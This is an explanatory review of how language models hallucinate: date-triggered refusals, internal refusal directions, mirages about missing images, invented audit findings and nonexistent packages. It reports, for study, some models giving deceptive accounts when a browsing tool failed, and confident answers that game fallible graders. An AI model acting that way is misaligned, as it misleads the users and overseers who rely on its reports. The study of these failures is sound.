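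All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Nearly all questions about such events mention a year. The model declined none of the 296 questions about earlier facts, although it got 156 of them wrong. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man. The date in the question therefore appears to trigger the refusal, and there is little sign that the model was detecting gaps in its knowledge.

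Kazei then looked for the direction in the model's internal state that separates refusals from wrong answers. Shifting the state in that direction by about its own length made 97 percent of previously wrong answers start with a refusal phrase, mostly one beginning with "As". Only 30 percent became actual refusals, because the model often continued with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the opening words alone produced about the same share of refusals. Shifting the state the opposite way turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers and left 93 percent of correct answers correct. The direction controls how the reply opens, much as the choice between `The` and `I` did in the `payments.py` example, and has little effect on whether the model knows the fact.

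Kazei found a similar asymmetry using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. One feature was active before every refusal, and adding its direction changed the most probable first word to one that opens a refusal in all 30 cases tested. Kazei found no such feature for wrong answers. The features most associated with them reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. In this account, the model invents an answer through its normal answering process when the fact is missing, and no distinct internal state marks the invention.

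That negative result covers one autoencoder at one late layer. It captured only about half of the variation in the model's state and was trained on the base model, so a marker could exist elsewhere. *HalluSAE* (2026) does report features that promote hallucinations. For each prompt, it ranks features by how much they raise the score of the wrong token relative to the correct one, then keeps the top 100 of 131,072. But something in the network must push towards any wrong answer. A feature for Musk would qualify in the Elon Ganor example, although it is useful when the question is about Musk. The two findings are therefore compatible, unless the same features turn out to promote wrong answers across unrelated subjects.

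### What could reconcile the two defaults

Kazei attributes the default to training after pretraining. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5 percent of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly, which resembles Haiku's behaviour more than Qwen's. On PopQA, it declined 62.9 percent of questions, while Qwen3-1.7B declined 1.7 percent. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a training stage that creates refusals for questions the model tends to answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, although Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's Gemma 2 report as saying the model's data included examples that encourage refusals.

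Haiku's behavior outside the chat format supports this explanation. There, it behaved like Qwen and guessed pickleball. Pretraining produces guessing, and chat training can add a second default on top of it. Models could then differ in how strong the second default is and in whether an unfamiliar name or a recent date triggers it.

The questions also differed. Batkin's name was unfamiliar, but a circuit that responds to unfamiliar names should not respond to a question about something as familiar as the Oscars. Many of Kazei's questions may therefore resemble the Karpathy case more than the Batkin case. Kazei also read the state at the end of the prompt, whereas Ferrando and colleagues read it at the name. Training one base model with two different recipes, then measuring the state at both positions on both kinds of question, would separate these explanations.

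Both tendencies may also operate in the same network. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the answer or with one of the necessary documents removed. Before the first token of the reply, they computed:

margin = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts an abstention

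A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. In one example the margin was 3.25, which under softmax made the best answering token about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely as the best abstaining one. In 97.6 percent of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a median of 5.2 percent of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Components in earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and components in later layers reduced it, but often not by enough to produce an abstention. The margin was lower on average for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them to some extent, but it was still zero or above for 27 percent of them.

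Weakness of the later components can't be the whole explanation, because amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold hardly reduced mistaken answers. Amplifying the answering components only tenfold, by comparison, almost eliminated mistaken abstentions. The network evidently loses some of the information about whether a question is answerable when it adds the components together, since a small classifier that read them separately was right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin.

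These results also make it unlikely that each model family has its own default. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 had the lowest rate of mistaken answers, at 11 percent, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had the highest, at 41 percent. But in Kazei's test of earlier and smaller models, Gemma declined more readily than Qwen.

### The missing seahorse emoji

A last case concerns the output layer. In 2025, people noticed that ChatGPT could not handle the question of whether a seahorse emoji exists. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a reply in which ChatGPT repeatedly presented emojis, retracted them and contradicted itself, while Gemini and Meta AI answered without trouble. No seahorse emoji has ever existed, and a formal proposal for one failed in 2018.

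Theia Vogel, then an independent researcher, investigated the problem in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons from that post for the false belief that the emoji exists. The models may have picked it up from the many people who believe it and whose remarks are in the training text, or they may have generalised from the many other sea animals that do have emojis, as people may also have done. If the second reason is right, the emoji is a composed object, like an invented package name.

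Vogel used the logit lens, a technique from the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The lens applies the output layer to the model's state after each intermediate layer, which shows what token the network would choose if it stopped there. As *interpreting GPT* notes, the lens misses any information that does not correspond to a token.

Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang's explanation of the model's last step. To write an emoji, the model has to produce a final vector close to the stored vector for that emoji. For a seahorse emoji, it produces something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The output layer compares this vector with every token, and the closest one might be a fish emoji.

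An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the final vector contains "emoji" with strength 2, "sea animal" with strength 1.5 and "horse" with strength 1, and a token's score is the sum of the strengths of the parts it shares with that vector.

| Token | Shared parts | Score | Probability among existing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji | emoji, sea animal, horse | 4.5 | None, because the token does not exist |
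| Fish emoji | emoji, sea animal | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| Horse emoji | emoji, horse | 3.0 | 0.31 |
| The word "seahorse" | sea animal, horse | 2.5 | 0.19 |

The best match is missing, so softmax divides all the probability among the other candidates. Real models are more complicated, partly because many of them build an emoji from several tokens. But once a fish emoji is in the text, the model can process it as a fish, which would explain why ChatGPT kept correcting itself and then producing another similar but wrong emoji.

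A model can't detect an invented package name in the same way. Unlike the seahorse emoji, which has no token, `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` can be built entirely from existing tokens, so the model can output exactly the name it composed.

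## From 2025: describing images, files and code that the model does not have

A network can store facts about films and basketball players, but not the contents of an unpublished file. If the upload of such a file, `payments.py`, fails, the names of its functions are in neither the model's input nor its weights. From 2025, developers and researchers tested how models respond in this situation by removing the image or document that a question was about. Probability theory limits how accurate the answers can be without the missing material.

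### Two files, one input

Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, each try to upload a file called `payments.py` and ask, in the same words, what its retry function does. Both uploads fail. The function is called `retry_with_backoff()` in Ana's file and `charge_again()` in Ben's, but the model receives the same tokens from both programmers, so it computes the same probabilities. If `retry_with_backoff()` has a probability of 0.27, it has that probability in both sessions.

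Call everything the model receives X, the file F and the answer Y. Then for every possible file f:

P(Y = y | X = x, F = f) = P(Y = y | X = x)

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here it measures what the answer reveals about the file to someone who already knows the prompt:

I(Y; F | X) = Σ P(x, f, y) × log [ P(y | x, f) / P(y | x) ]

The sum is over all combinations of prompt, file and answer. Every ratio in it is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the mutual information is zero.

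Bayes' rule gives the practical consequence. Imagine a colleague who knows that the question came from Ana or Ben but not which, and who tries to work it out from the model's answer:

odds of Ana after the answer = odds of Ana before × (0.27 / 0.27)

The odds don't move, however many details the answer adds. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help either, since each step is also a product of X.

Ana's answer is still correct. How often this happens depends on how common the name is:

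P(correct) = Σ P(model writes the name | x) × P(file contains the name | x)

If 5 percent of the programmers who send this question have a function called `retry_with_backoff()`, and no other name is as common, a model that always gives that name is right 5 percent of the time. Without the file, no model of any size can do better on average, and more training can only bring a model's guesses closer to the most common name.

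The condition "given the prompt" matters because a prompt can contain clues about the file. If Ana had asked about "the backoff function", her wording would have made the right name more likely, but the model would only be using a clue from her own prompt. The argument also assumes that the model has no other access to the file. If the file was published, the model could have been trained on it, and an assistant that can read the disk could open the file after the upload failed.

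The reply "I don't see that file" also doesn't depend on what the file contains, but it can still be grounded because it describes the input, which the model does have.

### Changing the source

Renaming the function in the file and repeating the question is a swap test, which works for any source that an answer is supposed to describe. The best replacement is a name that no model would guess. If Ben renames his function to `lantern_42()` and the model then writes `lantern_42()` even once, the file must have reached it. If the model gives `retry_with_backoff()` in run after run, it either never received the file or failed to read it. The answer has to match the new source, because sampling alone can produce a different name, such as `retry_payment()`, on the second try without any file.

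Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, turned this comparison into a measure for models that answer questions about images. They define a model's grounding as:

G = average of KL( answers given image V ‖ answers given image V′ )

V and V′ are two images drawn independently for the same question. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if there are two possible answers and the model gives the first with probability 0.95 for one image and 0.05 for the other, the divergence is 0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19, or about 2.65.

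A model with a positive G can still give wrong answers, since it can respond to an image but misread it. G is an average, so a model that reads charts well but ignores X-rays would also score above zero.

### Charts that OpenAI removed

The simplest version of the test is to ask a model about a source that has been removed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes removing every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

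OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, a model can earn a high reward by giving a confident answer that a fallible grader accepts. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In some tasks, OpenAI had removed important content from the user's request, such as the image a question was about. In others, a web-browsing tool returned error codes. When the browsing tool failed in testing, o3 gave deceptive responses 61 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5.

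These tests closely resemble the training, so they don't show how GPT-5 would respond to other kinds of missing input. The improvement did not last, either. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on CharXiv without its images:

| Output rules in the prompt | GPT-5.1 answered anyway | GPT-5.2 answered anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as an integer and nothing else | 34.3% | 88.8% |
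| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributed part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following the strict rules more closely, since those rules give a model no way to mention a missing image. The rate also rose under the lenient rules, so the strict rules can't be the whole reason. OpenAI did not publish a figure for the original GPT-5 on this version of the test, so the increase from 9 to 34 percent may reflect a harder test as well as a different model.

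OpenAI reports that over the same period, the rate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7 percent with GPT-5.1 to 1.6 percent with GPT-5.2. Deception here includes invented facts and citations, as well as false claims about which tools a model ran. A model can therefore improve on the average request while getting worse at noticing that a chart is missing.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 test prompts. Prompts in the first set need a tool the model does not have, such as one for reading files, and those in the second have a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. The programmer's question belongs in the second set. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8 percent of the first set and 93.8 percent of the second.

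### Mirages

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of missing images, defines a mirage as an answer that describes an image the model never received and expresses no doubt. It reserves "hallucination" for invented details about an input that the model did receive, but a mirage is also a hallucination in the wider sense of the word.

The researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most models. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, so an answer describing it is a likely continuation.

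GPT-5 graded the answers, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. This rule would also count a short, confident guess that describes nothing, but the paper's examples are detailed. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd, though it had no image of either.

Models also contradicted each other about the same missing image. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney, with its filtering units and tubules, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, with its branching fibres. The features each model listed fit the tissue it named, just as the two arguments fitted `retry_with_backoff()`. When asked which object in the sky a picture showed, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon.

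Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from a missing skin photograph, heart trace, brain scan, chest X-ray and tissue slide, 200 times for each. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but diseases were more common in total, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Repeated answers show which diagnoses the model favours for that wording, so agreement among them is not evidence that the model received an image.

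The models produced fewer mirages in their consumer apps than through the programming interfaces. That difference disappeared when the researchers added a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". The diagnosis prompts contained the same line, so they test what happens when the software wrongly reports an attachment. A program can make this error if it records an upload before checking that it worked.

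### Right answers without the picture

A model can score well on a test of vision without seeing anything. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six image and video benchmarks, first with the images and then without. Without them, the models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy. The counts for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, show how much this varies:

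| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |

Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. The figures for Gemini-3-Pro don't fit that claim, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run. Its accuracy was 32.1 percent without images, and the images added 36.7 points. The shares also include lucky guesses, since the questions have up to five options and random choice would score at least 20 percent.

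Even so, 44 percent is well above chance, even though the mutual information between those answers and the images is zero. The models got the extra points from the text. A question may mention a symptom that usually goes with one disease, or its wrong options may be implausible. Some questions were probably also in the training data, since telling Gemini-3-Pro the name of the benchmark raised its accuracy.

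To show how well a model can do from text alone, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model without vision on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat the leading image models, and radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is a poor measure of the ability to read X-rays, but weaker evidence about the image models, because the small model had been trained on questions written in the same way.

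The researchers then removed every MicroVQA question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without images, which left only 240 of 1,042. The number removed overstates how many questions could be answered from the text, because three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about half the questions by luck (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). On the remaining questions, with the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent, slightly below chance. It had answered all of these questions incorrectly without images, so it would have scored zero by repeating its earlier answers. The low score therefore suggests that it often chose the same wrong option with the image as without it.

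When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates in two modes, a cautious one when it treats the task as guessing and one that exploits hidden patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if an image were there. The result fits that explanation, but they did not examine the model's internals. The added sentence also included a request for a reason based on the model's knowledge, which could lower the score by itself. The model had no information about the image in either condition, so the drop reflects a change in how it used the text.

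### Why training permits it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training objective. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it, and prove that their average training penalties differ by:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A is the correct answer in the training data, V is the image, Q is the question and H is the entropy. This quantity describes the data, unlike the zero in the `payments.py` argument, which describes a model's output.

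When an image always settles the answer to a yes/no question, a model that ignores the image has an extra penalty in training. The penalty is 1 bit per question if "yes" is correct half the time, but only 0.47 bits if the wording of the question makes one answer 90 percent likely. Training therefore does less to make a model use the image when answers are more predictable.

A second result is that the training penalty does not depend on what the model would write without an image, because ordinary training examples always come with the right one. Ahmed and colleagues assume that when an image is missing, the model averages over the images that its training data make likely for that question. They did not observe this averaging inside a network. People tend to photograph and publish what is unusual, so the averaging would explain why the imagined scans show so much disease.

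Their remedy is to supply the missing examples. Each training question appears once with its own image and three times with a substitute: a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of another kind. The correct response to each substitute is to decline. They did 15 training runs across ten open models and tested the results on 1,000 questions, each shown in the same four ways. The mirage rate fell in every run, from between 45 and 88 percent to between 3 and 18 percent. Blank images no longer led to any mirages.

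The trained models also sometimes wrongly declined to answer when given the right image. Four training runs of one model that differed only in random seed did so between 3.5 and 25 percent of the time. Training on general refusals did not have the same effect as training on substitute images. OpenAI had also reduced how often GPT-5 described content it did not have by training it on requests with missing content, so the two results support each other.

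Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The programmer would face the same problem if an upload delivered a stranger's `payments.py`. A name copied from that file would pass the swap test, because it changes with the file the model received, but it would still be the wrong name for the programmer's function.

### An audit of documents that may not have loaded

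Outside controlled tests, it is often unclear whether a source reached the model. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "fragile" for "robust") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

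| Papers per request | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

When asked to find absurd phrases in eight papers per request, the model returned complete tables of findings with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons. It made up phrases that fit the task, including "telepathic squirrel", "quantum-powered toaster" and "flying pancake", which do not appear in any of the papers.

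The researchers gave the model links to the papers instead of the text, so it had to fetch every document. It may have failed on larger batches because it had too much text to read or because it received hardly any. Parekh and colleagues call this the main weakness of their design. The small step from seven papers to eight makes gradual overload a less convincing explanation, but the larger batches contained different papers and the study scored only one run of each kind.

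The four correct findings don't prove that the model read those papers. "Dolphin choir" made up 37 of the 60 absurd phrases, so a model that had read it in one paper could be right about others by repeating it. For a paper that contained "volcano dance", the model reported "disco dance" in the right place, which may be a sign of partial reading, but this is a single case.

A better experiment would keep eight papers per request and paste the papers' text into half of the runs. If the inventions disappeared when the text was supplied, failed retrieval would be the likely cause. Changing the planted phrases would also help, because a model that has read even part of a paper should sometimes report the new phrases.

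### Present but poorly read

The independence argument no longer applies when the text is in the input. But the model may still miss the relevant passage, so its answers can depend on the source only some of the time. Wu and colleagues saw this happen when retrieval heads attended to the wrong part of a long text.

The swap test can estimate how often. Suppose the model reads the right line in a share r of its runs and otherwise guesses as if the file were absent. If it would guess the correct name with probability b, then:

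P(correct name) = r + (1 − r) × b

For Ana's file, b is 0.27. If the model names her function correctly in 60 percent of runs, r is (0.60 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.45. So the model read the line in fewer than half of the runs, although most of its answers were right. With `lantern_42()`, b is practically zero, so r is practically equal to the success rate. If the file never arrived, r is 0.

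A related case is a question about something the supplied documents do not contain. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on such questions. A program filled a database with made-up facts and generated documents from it, so Roig knew exactly what they contained. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer to them was an invention.

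Each model ran at four temperatures, and the figures below use whichever temperature gave the fewest inventions. The columns show the length of the input in tokens.

| Model | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

As inputs get longer, the lowest rate achieved by any model rises from 1.19 to 3.19 to 10.25 percent. This overstates the effect of length, because only 11 of the 35 models took the longest test, and the best model at shorter lengths was not among them. Qwen3 Next, which had the lowest rate at 200,000 tokens, rose from 7.04 to 10.25 percent. The rate still rose with length for most models, and it rose sharply for GLM 4.6. A few weak models invented less with longer inputs, but they also got worse at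 most other questions.

Models that find facts about equally well can differ greatly in how often they invent them. With 32,000 tokens of context, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 91 and 90 percent of the questions whose answer was in a single document. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to only 3.37 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 49.50 percent for Llama. A model needs only one match in the text to copy a name, but "not mentioned" is justified only if there is no match anywhere. Roig suggests that the developers of the better models trained them specifically to avoid inventing answers.

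The answer "not mentioned" can be based on the documents, unlike an invented answer. If someone adds the missing person to one of the documents, a model that reads well will change its answer.

### Bug reports about code that curl does not contain

Software maintainers have also encountered invented functions. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. In a January 2024 blog post, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, he described a security report written with Google's chatbot Bard. The report combined details of old curl flaws into a new one that did not exist.

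A report from May 2025 claimed that curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol, could corrupt memory. It named a function that the developers could not find in the code. By July, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20 percent of the year's security reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5 percent of all reports identified a real vulnerability. The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

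curl's source code is public, so a model could have recalled parts of it, and anyone could have pasted the relevant file into the prompt. Nobody outside can tell whether the senders did. For a function that is in neither curl nor its libraries, it makes little difference, because the name cannot have come from a correct reading of the code. The developers still have to search for it, and a report that names a real function takes longer to dismiss.

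Tools that examine the actual source code have done much better. In autumn 2025, Stenberg praised a list of possible defects that the researcher Joshua Rogers had compiled with AI-based code analysers, and the project fixed dozens of them.

### Do a model's words refer?

Philosophers also ask more generally whether the names in a model's output refer to anything, a question Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen discuss in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). A model trained only on text has never met Shakespeare or seen a tree, which seems a good reason to say that its words are not about them.

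Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this reason is weaker than it looks. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history outside the speaker's head. In Saul Kripke's version, someone first gives a thing its name, and later speakers learn the name from earlier ones. A person can therefore refer to the mathematician Peano even if they know almost nothing about him or have false beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words may also refer, because its training text comes from people whose words have such histories.

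Kripke also requires each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is doubtful whether a model has intentions. This objection applies to every name a model writes, but invented names have a further problem even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right.

When Ben's file is in the prompt and a model copies `charge_again()` from it, the name in the answer comes from the function Ben wrote. If the model composes `retry_with_backoff()` without the file, the name doesn't come from Ben's code. Programmers have used "retry" and "backoff" for decades, and other people's projects may contain functions with the full name, but those uses have no connection to Ben's function.

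The sentence containing the name can still be about Ben's code. The model copied "the retry function in `payments.py`" from Ben's question, where it refers to `charge_again()`, so the answer is a false statement about a real function.

Ana's case is stranger, because her file does contain a `retry_with_backoff()`. Kripke discussed a similar coincidence. If a real detective turned out to have done everything in the Sherlock Holmes stories, that alone would not show that Conan Doyle had been writing about him. Similarly, the name in Ana's answer matches her function but did not come from it.

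Lanyado published `arangodb` on npm because ChatGPT had recommended a package by that name. Writers can now refer to that package, but ChatGPT could not have got the name from it when first recommending it, because the package did not yet exist.

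## In 2026: requests that take a nonexistent thing for granted

In 2026, several studies gave models requests that rest on a false assumption. In most of them, the experimenter planted the name of a nonexistent package, compiler flag or event in the request. The model only has to copy the name, so these tests measure whether it notices that the thing does not exist before describing it. One study instead asked for facts that the model could not know, on forms with no space to say that it did not know them.

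### Requests that nobody could fulfil

For *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026), Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 programming requests by hand, each with a note explaining why nobody can fulfil it. Some ask for a theoretical impossibility, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream of any length, using a fixed amount of memory. Others name something plausible that does not exist, such as the Rust crate `serde_ultra`. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, libraries requested in the wrong programming language, and textbook problems with a changed condition.

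Another 91 requests served as controls. The researchers made each one by changing an impossible request just enough to make it possible, for example by naming a real crate. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the 270 impossible requests but fail the controls.

The researchers gave each request once to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies using fixed rules and the attached notes. A reply that warned about a package and then used it anyway counted as a hallucination, while one that corrected a misspelled name counted as correct. The grader agreed with human labels on 94 percent of 138 replies. That figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers re-examined every disagreement before settling the labels.

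The models hallucinated on 54 percent of the impossible requests and refused 31 percent. They gave a sound answer to the remaining 15 percent, for instance by fixing the spelling. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests, so they refused few impossible requests because they refused very little in general, not because they had been carefully tuned against excessive caution.

### An answer about `dotenv-vault-lite`, line by line

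In this study, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave instructions for `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that does not exist. Its answer closely follows the documentation for `dotenv`, a real npm package that loads settings from a file named `.env`. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on the same request.

| Part of the answer | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| "Here's how to use" | A common opening for instructions, which leaves little room to say that the package does not exist |
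| `npm install dotenv-vault-lite` | The standard install command, with the name copied from the request |
| `require('dotenv-vault-lite').config();` | The usual line for starting `dotenv`, with the false name in place of the real one |
| `const dotenv = require('dotenv-vault-lite');` | Another standard line, in which the variable still has the real package's name |
| `path: '.env.production'` | `dotenv` has a `path` option |
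| `encoding: 'utf8'` | `dotenv` has this option too, and `utf8` is its default value |
| `debug: true` | Another real `dotenv` option |
| Advice never to commit `.env` files | Sound advice for any package that reads such files |

The code would run if a programmer replaced the false name with `dotenv`. The model therefore probably recalled most of the answer and attached it to a name from the request, though nobody has traced how the network produced these lines. Each line was thus a good prediction, and the answer looks competent because most of it is correct for `dotenv`. As written, the install command fails unless someone has registered the false name.

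Other models added background that would discourage a programmer from checking. MiniMax-M3 described the nonexistent `@secure-io/sanitize` as a Microsoft package for cleaning HTML submitted by users, a job that a website's security can depend on. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, described a nonexistent Rust compiler flag as still unstable, then wrote a troubleshooting table for it.

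Two thirds of the hallucinations came without any warning. In another 19 percent, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, but then wrote the code anyway. The share with warnings was 4 percent for the two oldest models and 29 percent for the three with the lowest hallucination rates. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later to act on it. The trend across all 17 models was weak, though, and the grader matched human labels for this behaviour only 67 percent of the time.

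### Theorems and package names

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, but only somewhat better on plausible things that don't exist:

| Model size (parameters) | Number of models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | Of these, npm packages and Rust crates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
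| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This is probably because people write about impossibility far more often than about nonexistence. Textbooks and lecture notes explain that counting distinct items exactly takes memory that grows with the number of those items. A model can recall such results, a larger model recalls more of them, and one theorem rules out many different requests. But hardly anyone writes that `serde_ultra` does not exist, so the model has to infer it from not recognising the name. That inference is unreliable because an unfamiliar name usually belongs to a real but obscure package.

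Bayes' rule shows how weak the inference is. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 percent of the packages users ask about exist, and that a model recognises a share k of the real ones and none of the false ones. Then:

P(real | not recognised) = 0.99 × (1 − k) / [0.99 × (1 − k) + 0.01]

If the model recognises 80 percent of the real packages, one it doesn't recognise is still real 95 percent of the time. That falls to 83 percent if the model recognises 95 percent of them, and to about half if it recognises 99 percent. Knowing more packages therefore does little to help the model tell whether an unfamiliar one is real until it knows almost all of them. But a model that doesn't recognise a package has no basis for describing its options, whether or not the package exists, and could say that it doesn't know it.

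Misspelled names are easier to handle because the model has learned the correct name well and can predict it from the context. The models used a misspelled package name on 14 percent of such requests. When the request named something nonexistent, they used it 94 percent of the time for npm packages, 87 percent for Rust crates, 63 percent for Python packages and 33 percent for Java APIs. Registry size can't explain this order, since Rust's registry is much smaller than npm's. Each category had only 6 to 20 requests, so the particular names may have affected the rates.

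*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a better result with ten planted Python packages and a coding model that runs on the user's own computer. The model tried to install only one of them, `ultrarag`, under the requested name. It replaced three others with similar names, such as `fastyaml` for `fastyamlparser`, and six with real packages such as `torchvision`. *Names Can Hurt* describes all nine replacements as refusals of the planted name, but replacing a name does not tell the user that the package does not exist. Some of the planted names, such as `torchvisionx`, are so close to real ones that a model could treat them as misspellings.

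The comparison by size in *Refusing the Impossible* also has weaknesses, because the 12 smaller models ran with compressed weights and the five larger ones at full precision, and the models came from different developers and years. The cleanest comparison is between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe. Each hallucinated on 46 percent of the impossible requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on theory (26 percent against 30) but not on plausible nonexistent things (80 percent against 79). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, accepted all 22 nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates.

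MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, was the exception. It hallucinated on 31 percent of requests for plausible nonexistent things and on 50 percent of those for npm packages and Rust crates. It accounts for most of the apparent progress in the top size group. The other four large models averaged just under 70 percent on plausible things, which is hardly better than the medium-sized models, and about 94 percent on packages and crates, which is slightly worse.

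MiniMax-M3 writes out long reasoning before it answers. On 28 of the 361 requests, including eight solvable controls, it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without answering. When the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, 23 of the 28 runs finished. Long reasoning may have helped it doubt false names, but reasoning alone is not enough. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill hallucinated on 68 percent of the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size without a reasoning phase, did so on 37 percent.

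### Questions and routine tasks

The study put each request into one of ten standard phrasings. Models hallucinated on 64 percent of requests that asked for an example for "our internal docs" and 63 percent of those about modernising a service. The rate was 44 percent for requests that began "Quick question" and 43 percent when the user claimed to be learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline or an instruction from a tech lead had rates in between, so pressure alone was not the main factor.

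A plausible explanation is that internal documentation normally describes software a company already uses, so an example naturally comes next. In training text, a beginner's question is more often followed by a correction. The study did not test this explanation. Each request also appeared in only one phrasing, so comparing phrasings meant comparing different requests. The order of the phrasings stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but the 21-point gap between documentation and questions is highly uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 8 to 34 points.

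Differences between requests explained 34 percent of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15 percent. For 10 of the 12 nonexistent npm packages, at least 16 of the 17 models hallucinated.

### Closed models

Dasu and colleagues did not test any of the leading closed models, which users can reach only through a company's own service. Churilov found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are both closed, invent npm packages when the request contains no false name, but this finding does not show how they respond to a false name.

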